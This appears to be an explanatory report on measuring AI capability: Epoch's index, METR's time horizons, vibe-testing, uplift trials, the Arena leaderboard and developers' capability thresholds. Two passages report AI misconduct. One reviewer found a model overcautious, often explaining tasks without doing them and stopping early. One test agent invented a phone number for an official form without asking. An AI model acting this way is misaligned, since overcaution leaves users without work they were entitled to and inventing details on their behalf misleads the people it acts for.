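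The mathematics comes from item response theory, which test makers use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. The main difference is that Epoch treats a whole benchmark as one question, because many benchmarks have no published results for individual tasks.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of its tasks by timing how long people take to do them. The current version of its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), starts with 170 tasks, the shortest of which take about a second. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person about three seconds, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours, and the longest task takes 30 hours.

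Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR counts only the successful attempts and uses the geometric mean of their times as the length of the task, t. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, t is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no usable human times for 21 tasks, so it relied on researchers' estimates.

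An AI agent then tries each task about eight times, and METR fits the curve

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)).

Here α measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the success rate is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. On a chart, it is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. Suppose h is one hour and α is 1, with logarithms to base 2 so that each doubling of task length adds one unit. The model should succeed on 88% of 15-minute tasks, 73% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 27% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 23 minutes. The real curves are flatter, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

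A time horizon of one hour refers to tasks that take humans an hour. People often mistake it for how long an agent can work on its own, but agents usually finish the tasks they can solve much faster than humans do, as Thomas Kwa pointed out in a January note for METR (2026).

### One set of results, two curves

If log h is the capability C and log t is the difficulty D, METR's formula has the same form as Epoch's. Epoch estimates difficulty from models' scores, while METR measures it in human time. *BRIDGE* (2026) combines the two approaches. It learns difficulty from model results, then calibrates it against human times to predict how long people would need for new tasks.

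The charts look different mainly because Epoch plots C while METR reports h, which grows exponentially when its logarithm rises in a straight line. Ho and colleagues compared models that had both measures and found that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Their best fit was h = e^(3.69C − 4.58), with h in minutes. They found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. At that rate, the formula gives the following results over two years.

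| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2.00 | 2.55 | 3.10 |
| Time horizon | 16 minutes | 2 hours | 16 hours |

The same models improve steadily in the first row and explosively in the second. The match is even closer on METR's own data, where Drew Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability with item response theory, rescaled it, and got almost exactly the logarithm of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). Even counting the tasks a model solves gives much the same picture, since Lewis found that the horizon roughly doubled with every extra 6% of METR's tasks solved.

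Lewis uses a single version update to test whether the second row shows how capable the models are. METR's horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the update would have added 426 minutes, more than all earlier progress in computing combined. Measured in doublings, the update looks far more ordinary. It added 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds, and Opus 4.5.

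Lewis concedes that the example may be unfair, because both numbers are very uncertain and Opus 4.6 was above the trend. But the same pattern appears in any exponential growth. If horizons double every six months, the last seven months always add more than all the earlier months combined.

He also has an explanation for the exponential that has little to do with AI, which is that the time people need for a task rises very steeply with its difficulty. A mathematics student might take an hour to answer an exam question that would take an educated beginner weeks with the textbooks, but few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times more capable. Psychologists also find that response times vary by multiples. If small steps in difficulty multiply human time, steady gains in ability will produce exponential growth in horizons. The length of a task would also depend on who is doing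 it. Kwa and colleagues saw this when they timed work on METR's own software, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

One could answer that time is what matters, and that someone who can do in an hour what takes others weeks is hundreds of times better at it. Lewis accepts that the numbers are consistent with this. But it would also mean that a child who goes from times tables to a doctorate improves by many orders of magnitude, and that an AI system could be 1,000 times better than an average expert and still be well short of the best people.

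Neither view affects the horizon as a measure of time. Hours are a ratio scale, so the claim that models now complete tasks twice as long as they did in the spring doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. METR's own claims are mostly of this kind. In his January note, Kwa wrote that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, and that the rate of improvement matters more than any one model's horizon. But people often use the chart to argue that AI itself is improving exponentially, which follows only if capability is proportional to hours.

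### What decides the size of a step

Epoch's straight line avoids absurdities like the one about Opus 4.6, but Lewis argues that the size of its steps depends more on the logistic curve than on the data. Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler curve, a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. By Lewis's account it fitted the scores just as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve, so the data can't show which curve is right. On the logistic curve, a rise in score from 27% to 50% is the same size step as a rise from 88% to 95%. On the simpler curve, the second step is less than a third of the first.

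This matters little for the overall trend, as Lewis says. Replacing every model's ECI with its rank still leaves a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of numbers. But ranks are a poor measure of speed, because a company that split one big release into 100 small ones would seem to be moving 100 times as fast. Since even ranks fit this well, a good fit is weak evidence about the spacing between scores.

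Epoch's method also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same logistic shape, which can only be shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the calculation can still rank models but can't measure how far apart they are. This is a bigger problem for AI than for school exams because people keep designing new benchmarks to separate the latest models. If newer benchmarks pack their tasks into a narrower range of difficulty, a small improvement in a model will produce a large jump in its score. The slope α is meant to correct for this, but it does so properly only if the logistic shape is right.

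### The acceleration of 2024

Progress on both measures seemed to speed up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. METR's doubling time fell from about seven months to four. The two groups found nearly the same change in different data, and the obvious cause was the first reasoning models, which developers introduced that year.

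Lewis suspects that the tests caused at least part of it. Many new benchmarks appeared around the same time, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. When he reran Epoch's calculation, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as the older ones.

METR also combines different collections of tasks. Nearly all the tasks that take people less than a minute come from one collection, and most of the longer ones come from another, called HCAST. Progress speeds up at about the point where models have solved the first collection and start on the second. Longer tasks should separate models more sharply, since an agent has to get many steps right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a ten-step task 35% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish it 60%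 of the time. A constant rate of improvement would then look slow on the short tasks and fast on the long ones.

Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The slopes would also be steeper if AI progress really had sped up and Epoch's method had corrected for the new benchmarks as intended. But when Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data with constant progress, it falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time.

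### Epoch's position and the checks on other data

Epoch AI says in its guide to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that the scale is linear, so in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, and a steeper trend means faster progress. Epoch adds that other things people care about, such as time horizons, need not be linear in the ECI. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

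There is some evidence that the scale is not linear in impressiveness, if "impressive" means what people notice. On the original scale, GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by about twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, but many people had found the earlier improvement more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that more models were released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which made each one less striking, and that data on the older models were sparse. Lewis thinks the scale was never linear in impressiveness.

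Checks on other data support the general trend better than they support the acceleration. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the ECI with an index built from a different set of benchmarks. The two indices had a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions and showed similar rates of progress at the frontier, so the general trend doesn't depend on Epoch's choice of tests. But both sets of benchmarks may have shifted towards reasoning in the same years, and if so, both indices would share the distortion.

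Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified and again found exponential growth, but with a doubling time of about 70 days, roughly half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on their own tasks. They think the benchmark's time estimates are too low for the easiest problems, which would make early models look worse and growth look faster. They also repeated the analysis without the very short tasks and found that horizons grew about 20% faster from 2023 to 2025 than the long-run trend. The exponential growth therefore doesn't depend on combining two collections of tasks. It is harder to say whether the change of pace in 2024 depends on combining them, and Lewis counts the steeper trend on the longer tasks as evidence for his explanation.

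Epoch's own cross-checks on the acceleration are also ambiguous. Its mathematics benchmarks showed the speed-up and WeirdML did not. According to Lewis, all but one of the mathematics benchmarks date from 2024 or later, and the older one has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the rest. WeirdML is a single test with no join between old and new tasks, so he would expect steady progress on it. Epoch would expect the same if developers had not trained their models for WeirdML's unusual conditions. A real acceleration in 2024 remains plausible, given how much reasoning models changed what AI could do. But its size is uncertain, and the agreement between Epoch and METR is weaker evidence for the acceleration than it first appeared.

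Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress either. Nguyen and Fithian point out that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase, because tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2. They see no reason to expect difficulty to rise with human time over the next range as it did over the last. METR's latest horizons rely on new and longer tasks, on which difficulty might rise more steeply or more gently.

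### How uncertain the long horizons became

METR's tasks were nearly saturated by early 2026, which made the horizons of the best models very uncertain. In January METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

A week later METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of those that were eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This lowered the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times. Then Opus 4.6 came out with a horizon near the end of the new range too. In March METR (2026) published a study by Alexander Barry of how much the result depended on choices in the analysis. The study followed the discovery of a modelling mistake that had inflated recent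 horizons by up to a quarter. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 or similar models |
|---|---|
| Leave out the tasks that METR has published | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to about 9 hours |
| Fit a different but reasonable curve | Falls by up to 35% |
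| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Falls by 10–15% |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | Falls by perhaps 30%, with 0–60% possible |

The second row is odd because better performance lowers the horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and a single logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter everywhere, which moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at shorter tasks. Lewis sees this as another sign that the short and long tasks need different slopes.

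The large effect in the first row comes from a handful of tasks. Opus 4.6 always solved one published machine-learning task that Opus 4.5 had never solved, and it improved greatly on three others of the same kind. METR regards the scores as genuine because Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the published tasks and Opus 4.6 was good at similar work elsewhere. Even so, a few tasks can change the result considerably. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes, Lewis's version update would no longer be larger than all earlier progress.

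Task lengths are uncertain because people vary so much in how long they take. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of the researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The longest task lengths are more likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the ranking. This tends to inflate the horizons of the best models.

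As with METR's latest results, the trend is more certain than the individual horizons, since most of these errors affect all models alike. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times, so a consistent error in estimating those times could distort the measured speed-up in progress in 2025.

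### Whether one number is enough

A single scale also assumes that models differ mainly in one respect. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that a single general factor, called g, accounts for much of this pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a similar pattern in 591 language models, with an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests. The general factor in the models had a correlation of about 0.6 with model size.

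*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tests whether benchmarks of paid professional work measure anything that other benchmarks miss. Zhu took the scores of 421 model configurations, each a model at one level of reasoning effort, on twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Four of the benchmarks were economic, including GDPval, which uses professional tasks from many occupations. The main tests used only the 96 configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks.

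The first test was structural and checked whether economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. If they do, their scores should rise and fall together in a way that the general factor doesn't explain. Zhu found one dominant factor and no second factor distinguishable from chance, so by this test they don't.

In the second test, Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead explained 81%, a small improvement but larger than chance would produce. The improvement disappeared when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well overall. The extra factors also helped to predict the eight other benchmarks. The scores therefore seem to have more than one dimension, but the extra ones don't correspond to economic work.

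The two tests can give different results because, with 96 configurations, the structural test detects a second factor only if it is strong, while even a weak one can improve a prediction. Zhu concludes that anyone who claims a benchmark measures something distinct should say which test it passed.

Part of the general factor comes from the passage of time, because two unrelated abilities will be correlated across models if developers improve both every year. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the first factor's share of the common variation fell from 75% to 60%, although with so few configurations the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to more than 30 points. A single index therefore works best for comparing models released years apart. The smaller dimensions matter more when comparing models released within months of each other, as buyers usually do. Ho and colleagues found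 that Claude models did better than expected from their overall capability on SWE-bench Verified, and worse than expected on a test of recognising places from photographs. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

Time horizons vary even more between kinds of work. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in the real world.

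The general factor in model scores also differs from the one in people's scores. Lewis expects that a single factor would fit the scores much less well if people took Epoch's benchmarks or models took human IQ tests, because each set of tests suits the group it was made for. The ECI therefore has no point that marks human level, and no score on it would show that a model can do everything a person can.

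## Impressions from use compared with measured evaluation

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman left users to decide whether it was AGI. Many people answer such a question by trying the model or reading reviews from people who have. An impression-based assessment is a judgement that someone forms by using a model, without a fixed set of tasks, a scoring rule or a controlled comparison. Users often call this a "vibe check" or "vibe-testing". In a measured evaluation, testers keep the tasks, conditions and scoring fixed and report them so that others can repeat the evaluation.

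### How people form an impression

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people about how they test models and studied 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, news sites and YouTube. Of the respondents, 82% had vibe-tested a model, mostly by trying tasks from their own work and comparing answers side by side. Their criteria included correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and fit with the way they work (41%). Most respondents (86%) had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The respondents were volunteers from social media and nearly all technical, so ordinary users may behave differently.

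A vibe-tester chooses both what to ask and how to judge the answer, and reviewers of Astra chose very differently. In *GPT-6 Astra is a banger*, the software founder Claire Vo describes using her early access to retry projects that earlier models had failed to complete, including a feature for her own product and a way to control a small desktop display. Latent Space used more than 20 billion tokens on every practical task its writers could think of. They built replacements for four paid software services and concluded that Astra could do the work of an AI engineer. Peter Yang, who writes the newsletter Creator Economy, had planned to move all his ChatGPT tasks to Astra, but after less than a week he kept it for games, strategic advice and computer use, and went back to GPT-5.6 Sol for most routine work.

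Expectations were high before most people had tried Astra. The Algorithmic Bridge described the launch post as OpenAI's most liked ever and wondered what miracle Astra would have to perform to live up to it. Reviewers also tend to report what they can show. Matthew Berman's launch-day thread, which Code Newsletter reprinted, featured a SimCity clone that Astra still hadn't finished after five days of work. Readers of such a thread can't tell how many other projects the reviewer tried and dropped.

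Yang's praise for Astra's computer use and OpenAI's score on OSWorld 2.0 concern the same ability, but they differ greatly in the five parts of a capability claim.

| Part of the claim | Yang's review | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| System | Astra in ChatGPT | Astra in OpenAI's research environment or developer interface |
| Tasks | Ones he chose, such as drawing his portrait in an online paint program | A fixed set that works without internet access |
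| Conditions | Less than a week of use, with freedom to reword requests | Roughly 40 minutes a task, best score at any effort level |
| Compared with | His experience of other models | GPT-5.6 Sol (65.7%) and Claude Opus 5 (70.2%) |
| Threshold | "Good" | 72.6%, with partial credit |

Another tester could repeat OpenAI's test and check the score, which matters because OpenAI was testing its own model. Yang didn't say what would have counted as a failure, so nobody could repeat his test. Vo's threshold for success is no clearer. Her episode notes describe the product feature as finished in one shot in one place and as 90% there in another.

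### What users notice that benchmarks miss

Users notice matters of taste. In *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, reviewers at the media company Every liked Astra's writing and designs enough to keep them, but found that it added text and buttons nobody had asked for. A program that only checks whether an app works would not mark it down for these additions. The reviewers also thought Claude Fable 5.1 did better on complicated apps.

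Yang noticed that Astra lacked persistence and often explained how to do a task instead of doing it. OpenAI acknowledges in its user guide that the model can stop when people expect it to continue. OpenAI intends Astra to wait for the user's input on consequential decisions, and reports that the model never tried to get around a refused permission in an internal test. The same caution may earn Astra a good score in a safety test but annoy someone who wants a routine job done.

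Yang's more serious complaint was that Astra did not follow some of his written rules for producing a podcast, even after he had removed the outdated and conflicting ones. He hadn't had this problem with Sol or Fable. On its launch page, OpenAI calls Astra its best model for following existing templates. The two accounts could both be true, since following a slide template is different from following a page of instructions, but a buyer who relied on the launch page would not expect the problem Yang had.

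People also try tasks that no benchmark designer has thought of. The programmer Simon Willison gave Astra a picture of a Fabergé egg themed on the television series *Pluribus* and asked for a 3D model. Astra built it in about 18 minutes. Developers are unlikely to have trained a model for that exact request, so success at many such tasks is some evidence of broad ability.

### What distorts an impression

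Vo's choice of projects favoured Astra, because a new model can't do worse than its predecessors on tasks they all failed. Suppose two equally good models each solve ten of 20 tasks, though not all the same ones. If a reviewer tries the new model only on the ten tasks that the old one failed, the new model will solve about five and look like a breakthrough. Yang found problems because he also tried Astra on work that Sol already did well.

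Early access influences which models people write about. Latent Space was doing similar work with rival models, but published on Astra because OpenAI "was most generous with trial limits". Even if the praise is sincere, readers learn more about the model from the company that gave the most trial access. OpenAI also chose the customer testimonials on its launch page, which are all favourable.

Novelty also changes users' behaviour. Latent Space's writers say that Astra made them far more ambitious and that they built about a dozen tools in the previous month. Some of what they achieved may have come from trying projects they would not have given an older model.

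An experiment by Itzhak and colleagues suggests that a fluent or friendly style can also win people over. They asked language models to compare programming answers as four invented users would. If only one answer was correct, it won. Otherwise, the models judged qualities such as clarity and tone. With the benchmark's original wording, models judging as a beginner preferred GPT-5.1 to the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B only 3% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the questions as a beginner might ask them, GPT-5.1 won 77% of the time. Neutral rewording made almost no difference. The small model tended to write like a tutor whatever the question, while GPT-5.1 usually gave brief solutions. Human judges mostly agreed with the language models on the original questions, but the human check on the rewritten questions was inconclusive, so part of the reversal may reflect the language models' own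 preferences.

### METR's trial of 2025

People can also misjudge how much a model helps them. The strongest evidence comes from an uplift trial, which randomly assigns work to be done with or without AI and compares the results. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports this trial, run for METR with 16 developers. The developers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs, on large open-source projects where they had worked for five years on average. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

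Becker and colleagues defined the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative number means that AI saved time. They adjusted for the forecast difficulty of the jobs, because the coin flips had by chance put slightly harder ones in the AI group.

| | Change in time | Time for a job that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 61 minutes |
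| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers took longer with AI and, after months of experience, still believed that it had made them faster. They could generally judge their work reasonably well, since their forecasts of how long each job would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. But nobody did the same job twice, once with AI and once without, so they never saw how AI changed the time a job took.

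Screen recordings showed that with AI the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could make the time seem shorter, but the researchers found no clear evidence that this explained the result.

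The 19% slowdown occurred with the tools of early 2025, used by experts on code they knew very well. Becker and colleagues thought AI might already help a great deal on small or unfamiliar projects. The trial's finding that developers can misjudge how AI affects their speed is more likely to hold for newer tools, although it is based on 16 people.

### Why the next trial failed

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and collected more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) published the raw results: AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. It cut the new developers' time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR considered these estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved.

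The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had left out tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that take ten hours each without AI, and AI cuts five of them to two hours each but makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 40% of the total time. If the developer submits only the five jobs that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving.

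METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people. One developer completed none of the jobs assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once or worked on something else while one was running, so they couldn't easily say how long a job had taken.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much. It based this partly on conversations with the participants, a kind of evidence that had been very misleading in the first trial. The refusals are more persuasive, since people gave up paid work to avoid coding without AI, but they may have valued AI as much for making the work easier as for making it faster.

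Surveys can reach many more people than a trial. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, between February and April, how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers for the value of their work were 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value if, for example, a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in a tenth of the time but the project hardly needed one. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

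Researchers can avoid self-reports by looking at finished work. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long an experienced developer would need, without AI, to reproduce each change to OpenAI's Codex software. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents more than double a researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. METR's later study at Anthropic also suggested that the pace of research had roughly doubled. None of these estimates is as well controlled as a randomised trial, but together they make it very unlikely that the slowdown of early 2025 still applies to people who use AI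 heavily.

### Turning votes into a ranking

A public preference leaderboard collects impressions from many people under partly controlled conditions. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the best-known example, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Hiding the names prevents a famous brand from influencing votes, at least until users learn to recognise a model's style. Users still choose the requests and judge the answers however they like.

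Arena can't rank models by their share of wins, because some face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a rating R chosen to fit all the votes as well as possible. On Arena's scale,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If model A wins 64 of 100 votes against model B, its odds of winning are 64 to 36, or about 1.8 to 1. The formula converts these odds into a lead of 100 points. If B also leads a third model, C, by 100 points, A should beat C about 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. Only the differences between ratings matter, as on Epoch's index.

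The prediction for A and C assumes that preferences are consistent across opponents. This assumption can fail if, for example, A is best at code and C at poetry, and users give each pair different kinds of prompts. The method also needs a chain of comparisons linking all the models, and an unbiased sample of results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's sample was biased.

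### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues analysed data on two million votes and 243 models. They found that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions before it launched Llama 4. Choosing the highest of several ratings inflates the result, just as reporting the best of several test runs does.

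Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap means little, since it corresponds to winning 52% of votes and the margins of error overlapped. Two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

The paper is less convincing about the size of the advantage. Its summary of a simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that such numbers depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. It also said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer.

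Arena is right that fresh votes remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, but they don't remove the part that comes from choosing, among versions that really differ, the one Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this selection useful because it helps developers find their best model. But the model its voters prefer may not be the best for someone else, and a developer who selects for those voters' taste will gain more on Arena than elsewhere. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with live voters.

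Willison complained that Arena's first response didn't address the unpublished scores, which would help outsiders see how well each company was doing. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the results of all private tests and limit their number. Arena promised less than this. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. Several of the paper's contributors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but their statistical argument doesn't depend on their motives.

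### Making impressions systematic

An Arena vote records which answer someone preferred but not why. Researchers can learn more by giving people a written rubric, as Epoch does when it grades models on its own work, or by studying how a model reached its result.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends running a few long, realistic tasks and reading the records closely. In the first test, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes, the agent made a breathing-exercise app and submitted it with a privacy policy and the required forms. Apple approved the app ten days later. The researchers had to step in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of its login details.

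A pass-or-fail test would have recorded a success and missed several problems. The agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, and the app had a sound switch that did nothing. Only $25 of the roughly $1,000 cost went on making and submitting the app. The agent spent most of the money checking whether Apple had replied. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that testers state in advance which ability they are testing, do a dry run, monitor the agent as it works, record every human intervention, publish the logs and report the cost.

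One success shows that a model can do a task, but not how often it succeeds, so Kapoor and colleagues don't recommend such tests for ranking models.

Reading every record by hand soon becomes impossible. In an experiment by METR (2026), an AI judge read 5,305 transcripts of seven METR employees working with Claude Code and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time the employees had spent gave time savings factors of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, partly because people use AI where they expect it to help and sometimes for work they would otherwise have skipped. The figures also cover only work done with Claude Code. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is 2.5 times as productive overall. The judge also tended to overestimate human times, and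 employees who estimated their own savings gave lower figures.

AI readers can also help find faulty tests. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses written criteria to look for problems such as broken tools, guessing and unclear answer formats. *Transect* (2026) turns long transcripts into reports that link to the original passages, so a person can check each finding. These checks matter because an AI judge can apply a criterion consistently and still measure the wrong thing.

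### When an impression should change a belief

An impression is stronger evidence for a claim when the same experience would be less likely if the claim were false. Vo's display either works or it doesn't, and it would be very unlikely to work if Astra couldn't write the software for it, so her report is good evidence that Astra can do this job, even though she tried it only because earlier models had failed. METR's developers felt faster when they were slower, so a feeling of speed is weak evidence of a real gain.

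An impression is also enough when the claim is about the user's own preferences. If Yang finds Astra frustrating, he has a good reason to use Sol, whatever their benchmark scores. But he would need a test to claim that Astra generally follows instructions less well than Sol. He could give both models the notes from 20 old podcast episodes and the same rules, then ask someone to count the violations without knowing which model wrote each response. The test would take little effort, and he has some idea from experience what to look for.

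Reports of success from many users can show that Astra is useful for a wide range of work, but not that it meets a definition of AGI that requires matching people in every ability. Users mostly report on tasks they chose and may never try the ones Astra can't do. If they kept finding the same basic failure however they worded the request, that would be much better evidence on the question Brockman left to them.

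## How developers decide before release whether a capability is present

Developers have to decide before release whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, and the decision affects who may use the model. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

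Many such decisions depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions under a developer's safety policy. The developer describes a threshold in words and picks tests as proxies for it. Testers run the tests, allow for the chance that the model could have done better, and judge whether it has crossed the threshold. Outsiders may then check that judgement.

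### Thresholds in words

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers the development of new ones. Another threshold covers automated research, which Anthropic currently assesses only for research on AI itself. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and the more serious "Critical".

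| Threshold | Key wording | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Significantly help" people with a basic technical education to make and use such weapons | How much help is significant |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for new weapons | How good a substitute has to be |
| Anthropic, AI research | Replace all its researchers, or cause "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress | How fast progress would be without AI |
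| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices with known threats | How much assistance is meaningful |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | As useful as a "mid-career research engineer assistant" for every researcher | How to compare a model with an assistant |

Footnotes in Anthropic's policy define CB-2 more precisely. The weapon would have to be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The model's users would be a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and the experts the model replaces would number in the hundreds worldwide. Anthropic compares this team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, while OpenAI's framework uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. A fixed date matters because, if testers compared each model only with its predecessor, each small improvement might look insignificant even if together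 they made a weapon much easier to build.

Anthropic would consider its threshold for AI research crossed if models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress became twice as fast and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. The earlier wording left unclear whether the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers had to double, so Anthropic (2026) specified in April 2026 that it meant the pace of progress.

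None of these thresholds is tied to a specific test score. Anthropic writes in its policy that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed one.

### Why a failed test tells more than a passed one

Testing the biology thresholds directly would mean asking people to build weapons, so developers use safer tasks as proxies. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, lists uplift trials on a virology protocol and on a catastrophe scenario, several automated tests, and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model.

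An easy proxy test is most informative when the model fails it. Someone who can design a new pathogen can presumably find the mistake in a standard laboratory procedure, so a model that can't find the mistake probably can't design a pathogen either. But plenty of people could find the mistake without being able to design a pathogen, so a pass is much weaker evidence that the model can design one.

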